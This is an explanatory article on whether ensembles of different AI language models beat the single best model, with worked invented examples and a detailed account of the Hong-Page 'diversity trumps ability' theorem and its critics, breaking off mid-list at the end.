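# Whether a team of differently reasoning AI models beats the single best model

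## What is being compared, and how models are combined

A mixed team, which engineers call an ensemble, uses a fixed procedure to combine the outputs of different AI models into one answer. The members are usually large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. People who reason differently make different mistakes, so a group may catch errors that its best member would miss. This hope is older than AI. Lu Hong and Scott Page, who study how groups solve problems, formalized it in a 2004 theorem that admirers sum up as "diversity trumps ability". Whether something similar holds for AI models depends a good deal on what the team is compared with.

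In an invented example, a company wants to check 100 replies from its chatbot, and three models, A, B and C, label each reply safe or unsafe. Human reviewers have already labelled the same replies. Judged against their labels, A is right on 86 replies, B on 84 and C on 73. The company combines the models by taking the label that at least two of them chose for each reply, and this vote is right on 85.

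| Which models are right | Replies | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 62 | right |
| A and one other (16 with B, 4 with C) | 20 | right |
| B and C, but not A | 3 | right |
| A alone | 4 | wrong |
| B alone (3) or C alone (4) | 7 | wrong |
| None | 4 | wrong |

Model A is the best member, meaning the model in the team that is most accurate on its own. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, defines a vote's gain as its accuracy minus the best member's accuracy on the same questions. Here the gain is 85 minus 86, or −1. The table shows that B and C corrected three of A's mistakes but outvoted A on four other replies where A was right. *Hidden Clones* (2026) sorts questions in much the same way and labels them "misleading" when a majority overrules a correct best model.

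At least one model was right on 96 of the 100 replies, so the team's oracle accuracy is 96%. Oracle accuracy is the score of an imaginary judge who always knows which model to believe.

### Ways to combine models

In a majority vote, the team gives the answer that more than half of its members chose. Three models choosing between two labels always produce a majority. Five models facing a four-option question may split 2-1-1-1, which gives no majority, though a plurality vote would still return the option with two supporters. The papers use these terms loosely. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), for instance, defines its "majority vote" as the most frequent answer. Voting also requires a rule for ties. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats a tie for first place as an abstention, and also considers stricter rules under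 which a five-member team answers only if four or all five agree. Kim counts an even split as an error, so a team of two can never beat its better member, because it scores only when both are right.

Voting needs answers that can match exactly. Numerical estimates rarely do, so the usual way to combine them is some kind of average. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses a distinction from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. On a disjunctive task, such as a mathematics problem, one correct member is enough, provided the group recognises the correct answer. On a compensatory task, such as guessing a quantity, the group averages its members' answers, and the result improves when one member's overestimate offsets another's underestimate.

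The choice of average matters when estimates lie far apart. If three models estimate a quantity at 10, 100 and 10,000, the ordinary mean is 3,370, the median is 100, and the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 215. Probability forecasts have less extreme values. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) collects probability estimates from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and combines them by mean or median. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also considers a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest of ten forecasts before averaging.

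A system can also average models' predictions while they are still writing. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that average these probabilities across models, pick the next token and feed it back to all of them. This is difficult because different models split text into different tokens, so their lists of probabilities do not line up.

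An aggregator is a model that reads the members' answers and either selects one or writes a new one. Selecting can lose correct items that combining the answers would keep. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026), on biomedical question answering, gives the example of a question with two correct items, where each model finds a different one. A judge that must return one model's list unchanged gets only one item, while a rule that joins the lists can get both. In mixture-of-agents, several models propose answers and an aggregator writes the final one. Deeper designs add layers of models in between, each of which reads the previous layer's answers.

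In multi-agent debate, each model first answers alone. In each later round, it receives all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and may revise its answer. After a set number of rounds, a vote over the final answers usually decides the team's answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes this procedure for copies of one model, but a mixed team can follow it unchanged.

In routing, a router picks one model for each question before any model has answered, so only one answer is generated. If A were good at medical questions and B at legal ones, a router might learn to send medical questions to A and legal ones to B. A cascade, which is a related method, starts with a cheap model and calls a stronger one only when the first answer looks doubtful.

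Voting, selection, routing and cascades all return an answer that some member gave, so they fail when every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes this ceiling as 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all members miss, and credits the idea to the ensemble researcher Ludmila Kuncheva. In the example, β is 0.04, so the ceiling is again 96%. The ceiling does not apply to methods that can produce a new answer. An average may be closer to the truth than any single estimate, and *Compute as Teacher* (2025) points out that a model writing a new answer from several drafts can exceed the best of them. In debate, the ceiling applies to the models' final answers, but those may include one that no model proposed in the opening round.

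Oracle accuracy is easy to overinterpret. As Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) stress in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, the imaginary judge picks after learning which answers were correct, while a working router has only the question and perhaps some past records.

The other reason is luck. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may be right on one run and wrong on the next. Suppose models A and B each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. Any router that commits to one of them will be right half the time. The chance that at least one of two independent answers is right is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) separates these two quantities because a benchmark that records one answer per model reports something like the 75%, which readers may mistake for a target that better routing could reach.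 Two independent runs of A alone would also give 75%, so the extra 25 points don't come from A and B being different models.

### The four rivals

The easiest baseline for a team to beat is the average score of its members, which in the example is 81, the mean of 86, 84 and 73. A company could expect the same score if it picked a model at random for every reply, and *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a random router as its lower reference point. The comparison makes sense for someone who doesn't know which model is better, but it is a weak test for anyone who does, because using A for everything also beats the average.

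A stricter comparison is with the best member in hindsight, the model that scored highest on the test questions themselves. Here that is A, with 86. This comparison is slightly unfair to the team because the highest score can include luck. Even if three models were equally good, one would still come out ahead on any given 100 questions. Shihab and colleagues show that an ordinary confidence interval is not valid when the same data are used both to pick the best model and to measure the distance from it.

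Nobody can deploy a model chosen in hindsight, so it is more realistic to compare the vote with the best member chosen in advance, on separate questions. Kim picks the strongest model on a random half of the questions, compares it with the vote on the other half, and repeats this for 20 random splits. *LatentRouter* (2026) has a baseline of this kind called "Strongest", which is the model with the best results on validation data, the data researchers set aside for such choices. Suppose the company had tried its three models on an earlier batch of replies and B had come first. The vote would then be compared with B's 84 and would win by one point.

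These three rivals each answer a question once, while the team makes three calls. An equal-compute comparison removes that advantage by letting the single model use as many tokens, calls or dollars as the team. The most common method is repeated sampling with a vote, called self-consistency in the papers, in which one model answers the same question several times and its most common answer counts. Suppose A answers each question three times and gets 88 right by this method.

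| Rival | Rival's score | The vote's 85 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 81 | wins by 4 |
| Best member in hindsight (A, one call) | 86 | loses by 1 |
| Best member chosen in advance (B, one call) | 84 | wins by 1 |
| Best member at equal compute (A, three calls) | 88 | loses by 3 |

A team could beat its average member by four points and still lose by three to a single model given the same number of calls as the team, so a favorable report and a critical one could both be accurate.

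Whether a comparison is "equal" depends on which resource it matches. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six options: tokens spent on hidden reasoning, total tokens, money, waiting time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Few experiments can equalise all six, so the paper proposes separate tests for crediting the team with a gain and for ruling one out. The team gets credit only if the single model used at least as much of the chosen resource. A gain is ruled out if a single model did as well or better while using no more of that resource than the team. In the example, both sides make three calls per reply, so they are matched on calls but may not be matched on money. If C costs a tenth of what A costs, three runs of A cost more than the mixed team, and the three-point loss doesn't show which is better value.

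Debate makes the bookkeeping harder, because every model has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of single-model answers that use up the same tokens as one debate. With K models, T rounds, and r as the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the number is

KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r.

The first term counts the calls, and the second accounts for each model reading K − 1 messages in every round after the first. Five models debating for three rounds make 15 calls, and if r is one half, reading brings the total to the equivalent of 35 calls. Comparing that debate with a vote over five samples matches the number of participants but gives the debate about seven times as many tokens.

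### Three things called diversity

A mixed team gets its variety from differences between its models, which may be in training data, size or design. A single-model team combines the outputs of several runs of one model into one answer, so its variety has to come from differences between the runs.

One source of difference in reasoning is the prompt, the text that a model receives. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) compare three models answering the same question with one model answering three rewordings of it, taking a majority vote in both cases. Prompts can also assign roles. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), one model answers as up to 31 personas, and a vote combines the answers.

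The remaining source of difference is chance. Copies of one model with the same prompt differ only because they pick each token partly at random. Fortuna and Bertalanič compare a team of such copies to the "crowd within", a psychology term for one person's repeated guesses.

A team of three different models given the same prompt has two kinds of diversity, model differences and random variation. Giving each model a different role adds a third. Comparing a mixed team with one run of one model therefore can't separate their effects. Isolating the effect of using different models requires comparing the mixed team with a single-model team that makes the same number of calls.

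Disagreement alone is also a poor guide to useful diversity. In the example, C disagrees with A on 27 replies and is right on 7 of them, while B disagrees with A on 14 and is right on 6. Most of C's extra disagreements are mistakes. For this reason, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* defines diversity by weakly correlated errors, not by how far the estimates spread. When errors are weakly correlated, knowing that one model is wrong does little to predict whether another is wrong too.

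### Panels as checks on other models

The question matters in practice for AI safety, where developers increasingly use one model to grade or classify another's output because people cannot read every reply a chatbot gives. According to *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a lone model judge may favour text like its own, react to the order in which answers appear, or reward a style. One proposed remedy is a panel of judges from different model families, on the theory that unrelated judges will not share the same faults.

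MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, built such a panel for its safety test. The panel judges whether each reply from the system under test violates a written standard. *AILuminate* (2025), which documents the test, compares the panel to a jury and explains that it was used because a single off-the-shelf evaluator might favour systems from its own developer. The designers chose their combination rule partly to keep the false-safe rate low, so that few violating replies would pass as harmless.

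Plain accuracy doesn't show that distinction. Suppose 20 of the company's 100 replies are unsafe, and the vote's 15 errors are 4 unsafe replies that it passed and 11 safe ones that it flagged. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies a stricter rule, which accepts an output only when every judge agrees. Under that rule, an unsafe reply gets through only if all three models miss it, but a safe one is flagged if even one model objects. If all three models miss one of the 20 unsafe replies, the rule passes 1 unsafe reply instead of 4. It also flags 29 safe replies instead of 11, so the panel's accuracy drops from 85% to 70%. A company might still prefer the stricter rule if it considers one dangerous reply worse than many false alarms.

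## The theorem that diverse groups beat the most able

The chatbot panel in the invented example votes once, whereas the groups in Hong and Page's theorem search by taking turns to improve one shared solution until nobody can improve it further.

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) introduces its subject with a hiring decision. An organization with a hard problem tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90%. It could hire the top scorer, the 20 people with the next highest scores, or 20 people picked at random. Earlier research suggested that 20 good people would do better than one because they search more widely, but it gave little guidance on which 20 to choose. Hong and Page look for conditions under which the random 20 do better. An early version of their answer appeared in their 1998 working paper, *Diversity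 and Optimality*.

### Solvers and groups

Let X be a finite set of possible solutions, such as all designs for a gasoline engine. A value function V gives each solution a number between 0 and 1, such as the engine's efficiency. One solution, x*, has the top value of 1, and everyone is looking for it.

A problem solver is a function φ from X to X. If the search starts at solution x, it ends at φ(x). Hong and Page require two things of this function:

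- V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), so a search never ends at a worse solution than it started from.
- φ(φ(x)) = φ(x), so a solver who starts again from its own stopping point stays there.

A solution with φ(x) = x is a sticking point, or local optimum, for that solver. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches from a random starting point. This average is the sum of V(φ(x)) · ν(x) over all x, where ν(x) is the probability of starting at x and is above zero for every solution.

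The function φ depends on the solver's perspective, which is how it represents the problem, and its heuristic, which is how it looks for something better. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, illustrates perspective with a cook whose soup tastes bland. The cook sniffs the cumin, notices the curry beside it on the rack, and uses that. On a rack sorted by colour, the cook might have ended up with cinnamon. In the theorem, solvers are diverse if they get stuck in different places, regardless of how they got there. Hong and Page call this functional diversity and distinguish it from differences in race, gender or age, which may or may not accompany it.

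They don't fix a procedure for teamwork. They require only that a group never gets stuck at a solution unless every member would get stuck there. Taking turns meets this requirement, because when one member gets stuck, the next carries on from there. *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, criticises the theorem for needing an "effective aggregation mechanism" and leaving it undefined. But the requirement is specific and demanding. All members must judge solutions by the same V, recognise an improvement when they find one, and build on it. Steiner's disjunctive tasks, where one correct member can be enough, come close to this.

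### The assumptions and the theorem

Write Φ for the set of available solvers. Hong and Page make three assumptions about it:

- Difficulty: for every solver in Φ there is at least one starting point from which it fails to reach x*.
- Diversity: for every solution x other than x*, at least one solver in Φ moves away from it, so φ(x) ≠ x.
- Uniqueness: exactly one solver in Φ has the highest score. Call it φ*.

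The diversity assumption is a strong requirement on the whole set of solvers, because it means that together they never get stuck short of x*. Each solver can contribute little. As Page notes, the improvement need not be large, and nobody has to jump straight to the optimum. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) pointed out in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the assumption also needs a condition the paper left out, that no two solutions have the same value. Otherwise, a solver could move away from x without improving on it.

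Solvers are then drawn from Φ according to a probability distribution μ, which gives each one a chance above zero. Each draw is independent, so the same solver can come up many times. Thompson compares this to throwing a die. If Φ contains six solvers, 50 throws produce a team of 50 that probably includes several copies of each.

The theorem compares two groups of N₁ solvers. For the random group, Hong and Page draw N₁ solvers. For the high-ability group, they separately draw a larger pool of N solvers, rank them by individual score, and keep the top N₁.

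Theorem 1 then states that, with probability one, there are positive whole numbers N₁ and N, with N > N₁, for which the random group's joint score is higher than the high-ability group's.

The theorem guarantees that a random team will beat a team of the pool's best members for some team size and pool size, but those sizes may depend on which agents are drawn. It doesn't guarantee that a random 20 will beat the top 20 from a pool of 1,000. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) accept the proof but describe the result as a fairly weak existence claim about large numbers of agents. They argue that a manager can't use the theorem alone to decide how to fill a team of a given size.

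### Why the theorem holds

The proof has two steps, one for each group.

A large random group almost certainly has no sticking point in common except x*. To see why, let m be the probability of drawing the rarest solver in Φ. Take any solution x short of the optimum. By the diversity assumption, at least one solver moves away from x, so the chance that a randomly drawn solver sticks there is at most 1 − m. The chance that all n₁ members of a random group stick there is at most (1 − m) multiplied by itself n₁ times. There are |X| − 1 solutions short of the optimum, where |X| is the number of solutions in X. The chance that the group shares a sticking point at any of them is therefore at most

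(|X| − 1) · (1 − m)^n₁.

This bound shrinks toward zero as the group grows, fast enough that its sum over all group sizes is finite. The Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, then implies that if members keep joining, there is with probability one a size beyond which the group always reaches x* and scores 1.

The top of a large pool fills up with copies of the best solver, φ*. By the law of large numbers, the share of φ* in the pool settles near μ(φ*), its probability of being picked, so in a large enough pool the share is above μ(φ*)/2. Hong and Page therefore choose N to be at least 2N₁/μ(φ*), which ensures that the pool contains at least N₁ copies of φ*. These copies take the top N₁ places because no other solver scores as high.

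A group of identical copies does no better than one of them. The second copy starts where the first one stopped, and since φ*(φ*(x)) = φ*(x), it stays there. The high-ability group therefore gets the same score as φ* alone, which is below 1 by the difficulty assumption, while the random group scores 1.

Hong and Page acknowledge that the identical copies are an artefact of using a finite set of solutions. They report that in a more general version, the best solvers in a large pool become similar but not necessarily the same. In both versions, the mechanism is a loss of variety among the best solvers.

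### An example with two solvers

A small invented example meets all the theorem's assumptions. There are four solutions, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each equally likely to be the starting point. Solver A goes straight to the best solution from either of the two worst, but gets stuck at the one worth 0.75. Solver B can move only from the one worth 0.75, and it moves to the best solution.

| Value at the start | Value where A stops | Value where B stops | Value where A and B together stop |
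|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.9375 | 0.6875 | 1 |

Neither solver always finds the optimum, but if one is stuck at any other solution, the other can move. A is the single best solver. Ten copies of A still score 0.9375, because all ten get stuck at the third solution. Any group that contains both solvers scores 1.

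Suppose each draw is equally likely to produce A or B. A random group of ten then contains both unless all ten draws are the same, which happens 2 times in 1,024. (The bound from the proof is slightly higher, at 3 in 1,024.) With N₁ = 10 and μ(A) = 0.5, the formula for the pool size gives N = 40. A pool of 40 contains at least ten copies of A about 99.97% of the time. With these sizes, the random group almost always wins, 1 to 0.9375.

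The required sizes depend heavily on how rare the needed solvers are. If only one draw in 100 produces A, a random group of ten consists entirely of B about 90% of the time and scores 0.6875, well below what A achieves alone. The group needs 459 members to have a 99% chance of including A, so the theorem still holds, but only for much larger groups.

The pool also has to be large, or the best group will be diverse too. Page gives the example of a pool of only 15 solvers, where the best ten should outperform a random ten. He reasons that with so few solvers, the top ten must differ from one another.

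The example also illustrates the practical lesson Hong and Page draw from their result, that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it. B is a much weaker solver than A, but adding B to a group of A's raises the score by 0.0625, while adding another A doesn't raise it at all. They conclude that a measure of how differently someone thinks may be more useful than a test score for choosing team members.

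### The simulation

The simulation came before the theorem. Page recalls that, as an assistant professor at Caltech, he built a computer model of diverse problem solvers for fun and was surprised to find that diverse groups consistently beat groups of the best individuals. He then asked Hong to help work out which assumptions would produce that result.

In the published version, the solutions are 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent's search rule is an ordered list of three different step lengths, each between 1 and a maximum, l. With l = 12 there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible rules, and with l = 20 there are 6,840.

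Hong and Page explain the search on a smaller circle of 200 points. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) starts at point 194 and first checks the point one ahead, 195. If that is no better, it checks the point four ahead, 198. If 198 is better, it moves there and checks the point 11 ahead, which is point 9 because the numbering restarts after 200. The agent keeps cycling through its three steps until none of them leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starts.

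Groups search in the same way, one agent after another. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, call this a relay. Each agent searches until it gets stuck, and the next continues from that point. After the last agent, the first takes another turn, and the search ends when no member can find a higher point. Hong and Page also had agents search at the same time and found no apparent difference.

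They compared the agents with the highest individual scores with the same number of randomly chosen agents, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

| Setting | Best agents' group score | Random agents' group score | Random group's lead | Diversity of best group | Diversity of random group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, l = 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 | 71% | 91% |
| Twenty agents, l = 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 | 75% | 91% |
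| Ten agents, l = 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 | 74% | 94% |

Hong and Page report standard deviations below 0.03 for all the group scores, so the leads, though small, are not accidental. Thompson also reproduced the result with her own program. Grim and colleagues ran 1,000 random circles with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of them, with an average score of 94.82 against 92.53.

Doubling the group size from ten to twenty halved the random group's lead over the best group. With more places to fill, the best group had to include less similar agents, so its diversity rose and its score improved by more than the random group's. Raising l to 20 widened the lead, because it gave the random group many more kinds of rule to draw on.

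For the diversity column, Hong and Page compare each pair of agents and count the share of positions on their two lists that hold different step lengths. The rules (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) therefore count as completely different, although both agents look the same distances ahead. The set of step lengths that a whole group has between its members is more informative. On one of the circles that Grim and colleagues describe, all nine of the best agents had the steps 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve possible lengths. Random groups cover far more. In Reijula and Kuorikoski's replication with ten agents, nearly half of the random groups had all twelve.

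That difference accounts for much of the result. A group with all twelve lengths stops only at a point at least as high as each of the next twelve. A group with five lengths stops when none of those five reaches a higher point, even if another length would.

Even so, no possible rule can improve on some points. With l = 12 and random values, about one point in 13 is higher than all of the next twelve, or around 154 points on the circle. All 1,320 agents working together would still get stuck at any of them. The simulation therefore breaks the theorem's diversity assumption, as Thompson showed, and has to be treated as evidence separate from the theorem.

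The simulation also tests agents of almost equal ability. In one typical run that Hong and Page report, with l = 12, individual scores ranged from 84.3 to 87.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 and the ten random ones 85.6, a difference of only 1.5 points. As groups, the ten best scored 93.2 and the random ten 94.7. By contrast, the applicants' scores in the hiring scenario span 30 points, and those of the three models in the chatbot example span 13. The simulation can't show whether variety would make up for differences that large.

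### A group against one best solver

Both the theorem and the simulation compare one group with another, but retellings often change the comparison. In *The Logic of Diversity*, a popular account of Page's work, the diverse group outperforms "a single agent with a very strong heuristic". This does follow from the theorem, because the high-ability group in the finite version consists of copies of φ*. Copies add nothing, so beating the group is the same as beating φ* alone.

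The comparison with one solver doesn't need random draws. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, states a basic version that compares all the solvers in Φ working together with the best one alone. The diversity assumption implies that the full set always reaches the optimum, and the difficulty assumption implies that the best solver sometimes doesn't. Romaniega regards this as the whole content of the theorem and as close to a restatement of its assumptions.

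In the basic version, no group can score more than 1, so its lead over the best solver is at most 1 minus that solver's score. In the two-solver example, that is 0.0625. Page remarks in a footnote that if the best solver finds the optimum 99.9% of the time, a random group will not outperform it. Taken literally, this conflicts with the theorem, because a solver that fails from one start in 1,000 still meets the difficulty assumption, and a large enough random group would beat it. The remark makes sense as practical advice, because the lead could be at most 0.001 and might require an enormous group.

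In the simulation, the best agent scored 87.3 alone, the ten best scored 93.2 together, and ten chosen at random scored 94.7 together. Of the random team's 7.4-point lead over the best agent, 5.9 points came from using a team of good agents and only 1.5 from choosing its members at random. The full 7.4 points are relevant to deciding whether to use a team or its best member, while the slogan "diversity trumps ability" refers only to the 1.5.

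A further question is whether the winning group must include the best solver. In the two-solver example it must, since a group made up only of B's loses to A. In the theorem's proof, a random group that is large enough to contain every solver in Φ contains φ* as well. But weaker solvers can sometimes win without the best one, and an example of Romaniega's shows how. It uses the same four values, with three solvers that can be labelled P, Q and R:

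- P moves from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.75 to 1, and averages 0.75.
- Q moves only from 0.5 to 0.75, and averages 0.6875.
- R moves only from 0.25 to 0.5, and also averages 0.6875.

Q and R together outperform P here by Hong and Page's measure, the average value, although Romaniega writes that a group without P can't. They do so even though they never reach the optimum unless they start there. From 0.25, R moves the search to 0.5 and Q takes it on to 0.75. From 0.5, Q again reaches 0.75. Starts at 0.75 and 1 stay where they are, so the pair averages 0.8125 against P's 0.75. Neither Q nor R can get from 0.25 to 0.75 alone, which makes this a better illustration of teamwork than a case where one member fills a single gap in another's ability.

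All these wins depend on the group keeping any progress its members make. In Hong and Page's model, it always does. If the best solver goes first, the others either leave its solution alone or improve it, and once anyone reaches the optimum, nobody moves away from it. A majority vote can lose progress, as when the two weaker models outvoted the best one in the chatbot example.

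## Objections to the theorem, and which assumptions AI models meet

People have applied the theorem far beyond its mathematics. Grim and colleagues mention a brief to the US Supreme Court that cited it in support of diversity in the armed forces, and a philosopher who took it as evidence that democracy solves problems better than rule by experts. Much of the criticism concerns such uses, but some concerns the theorem and the simulation themselves, which also matters for AI models.

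### Is the theorem trivial?

Like Romaniega, Thompson argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The random draws only turn a comparison between all the solvers and the best one into a comparison between two groups. In her example, each throw of a die picks one of six solvers. Over 10,000 throws, the best solver comes up so often that the top 50 picks are all copies of it. The theorem then amounts to the claim that 50 solvers picked from the six outperform the best 50 of 10,000 picked from the same six. Because the draws repeat solvers, an employer could use the theorem only if applicants could be copied.

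The theorem also assumes that copies of an algorithm can't help one another. Thompson imagines ten copies of an algorithm painting a house. All ten paint the same wall, which ten people would be unlikely to do. Romaniega borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao work on a hard problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, 99 of them would add nothing. Romaniega suggests that the copies would more plausibly divide the work, or that a copy could improve an answer by working on it longer. The proof would then fail, because a large enough group of copies might do as well as any other group.

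Romaniega also gives a shorter proof, which makes the source of the advantage easier to see:

1. Take a starting point from which the best solver, φ*, gets stuck short of the optimum.
2. By the diversity assumption, some other solver can move on from there. Call it the helper.
3. The helper and φ* together beat φ* alone, because the helper improves at least one result and spoils none.
4. Draw solvers until the random group contains both of them, and make the other pool so large that copies of φ* take all the top places.

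This proof does not require the random group to reach the optimum. The group wins because it has the best solver plus a helper, while its rival has only the best solver. In an example with 12 solvers, Romaniega estimates that a random group needs about 17 members on average to include that pair, and about 36 to include all 12.

Defenders mostly don't deny that the proof is easy. Grim and colleagues reply that the simulation was always the main evidence and that the theorem only helps explain it. That concedes a good deal, since Page had presented the theorem as "a mathematical truth" that no later data could overturn. The theorem does seem mathematically trivial, but that leaves open the practical question of whether real top performers are so alike that a weaker but different colleague adds more than another top performer would. The theorem can't answer this because its assumptions make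 the top performers identical.

### Ties between solutions and between solvers

Thompson found that the theorem's original wording lacked the condition that no two solutions have the same value, and this led to a separate dispute. Her counterexample has four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver moves from b to c, and another moves from c back to b. At least one solver moves from each of a, b and c, so the diversity assumption holds, but no solver ever gets from b or c to d. The best solver, which reaches d from a, does as well alone as all three solvers do together.

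Daniel Kuehn, in a reply that Romaniega quotes, considers this a minor problem. He argues that shoppers who can't choose between one more apple and one more orange still reach the cashier, so a tie-breaking rule should be enough. Romaniega answers that such a rule would pick b or c, and the group still wouldn't know how to reach d. The problem goes away if the theorem instead assumes that at every solution short of the optimum, some solver finds a strictly better one. According to Grim and colleagues, Page had already added a sufficient assumption in 2007.

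Romaniega concludes from this repair that the theorem needs a more able solver, not diversity. But the helper has to be more able only at the point where the others are stuck. In the earlier two-solver example, B was much weaker than A overall, yet only B could help A. The mathematics is the same whether this is called diversity, as Hong and Page call it, or ability, as Romaniega does.

A tie between the best solvers is a stronger objection to the slogan. Hong and Page wrote that if all solutions have different values and all starting points are equally likely, there is a unique best solver. Romaniega disproves this with an example that works for values such as 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver moves only from 0.5 to 1. Another moves from 0.2 or 0.3 to 0.5 and stops there. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach the optimum, so no other group can beat a group of the best that contains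 both. Romaniega adds that ability is uncertain in practice, so several different solvers may in effect tie for best.

### Randomness or coverage?

Thompson attributes the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm, for example in testing whether a number is prime. If diversity were the cause, she argues, a maximally diverse group should do better than a random one. She ran the simulation with steps of up to 20 and groups of ten that had the maximum score on Hong and Page's diversity measure. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She also objects to calling the differences "diversity", since one could just as well call them "hostility" and advise managers to hire people who dislike each other.

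Kuehn rejects most of Thompson's critique but grants that her point about randomization is valuable. Grim and colleagues tested that point and disagree. They used a fixed rule, with no random choice, to build groups whose members covered as many step lengths as possible, and these groups did significantly better than random ones. Daniel Singer, one of the co-authors, also argues in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity explains the groups' success, and he concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it.

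The measure is the weak point because it ignores how many different step lengths a group uses. Ten agents with the rules (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2) get the highest possible score, since no two have the same number in the same place, yet they use only ten of the 20 step lengths. In Thompson's own run, the ten best agents score 120 out of a possible 135 and a sample of ten random agents scores 131, so the two groups look fairly similar. But the ten best use only ten step lengths between them, while the random agents use 19.

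So the coverage explanation fits better. A team does well when its members have many useful methods between them, however they were chosen. Choosing members at random is an easy way to get this coverage when nobody knows which methods are missing.

But one member could provide all the coverage. Thompson points out that a simple algorithm solves the simulation's problem perfectly by checking every point on the circle. Hong and Page's rules exclude this algorithm by allowing each agent only three steps. With l = 12, a single agent that could use twelve steps would have the same coverage as the most varied group possible. An AI model that knows many ways to attack a problem may be closer to that agent than to the ones in the simulation, in which case its users would gain less from adding other models.

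### When the best group wins

Grim and colleagues argue that the "best" agents in the original simulation are merely lucky, because the simulation gives every point a random value. Over 100 random circles, each of the twelve step lengths appeared in 20% to 30% of the best agents' rules, so no method was better in general. Real expertise should carry over to new cases. For example, an expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

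Grim and colleagues smoothed the circle to give agents a skill that carries over. They assigned random heights to only some of the points and joined these with straight slopes. The smoothing factor is the average number of steps between the random points. Certain methods then worked almost everywhere. At a factor of 6, the step of 1 appeared in 99.3% of the best agents' rules and the step of 12 in 99.9%. The short step lets an agent climb the slope it is on, and the long one gives it the best chance of crossing a valley.

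Groups of nine random agents beat the nine best agents up to a smoothing factor of about 4. Beyond that, the best group won by a small margin. At a factor of 6, it averaged 0.760 over 100 circles and the random groups averaged 0.756, a difference of less than half a point on the 100-point scale.

Other settings moved the crossover:

- **More methods to choose from.** At a smoothing factor of 8, the best group wins when steps go up to 12, but the random group wins when they go up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups lead once the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor.
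- **Group size.** Small groups gain more from having the best agents, and large groups gain more from random ones.
- **Tournaments.** If all members search at once and then continue from the best point anyone found, random groups do better than they do when members take turns, a difference that Hong and Page had not noticed.

Grim and colleagues also tested groups that mixed some of the best agents with random ones. In many respects, these did better than groups of only the best agents or only random ones.

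In *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021) changed the task in another way. They overlaid the random circle with a "stairway", a sequence of rising values that an agent can climb only with the right steps. In their later paper, when the stairway needed three different steps, groups of the best agents generally beat random groups at sizes up to about ten. The difference disappeared in larger groups, apparently because the random members again had nearly every step between them. Large random groups had a slight advantage when the stairway needed many steps.

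Reijula and Kuorikoski also re-examined an older Hong and Page model, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no choices and each method flips a fixed set of them. With strings of 20 choices and three methods per agent, they found no systematic difference between the best group and a random one, as long as the starting point and the order of the methods varied. When the group started where its members had been tested and used their methods in the same order, the best group won. They think the model is a poor test of both diversity and ability. Flipping the same choices twice cancels out, so an agent with four methods can reach at most 16 strings.

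The smoother circles are probably the better comparison for general-purpose language models. A model that does well on one mathematics test tends to do well on the next, so its score reflects more than luck on a particular set of questions. That favours picking strong members, especially for the small teams that people usually build. The simulations can't show how large the advantage would be, because their margins depend on invented landscapes.

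### A theorem in which ability wins

None of these simulations lets a member make the solution worse. Romaniega drops this condition for one of two groups and proves an opposite result, "ability trumps diversity". Its assumptions are:

- At every solution, each member of a group has some chance of taking the next turn.
- If one member changes a solution and the next changes it straight back, the group is in disagreement. It stops and returns that solution.
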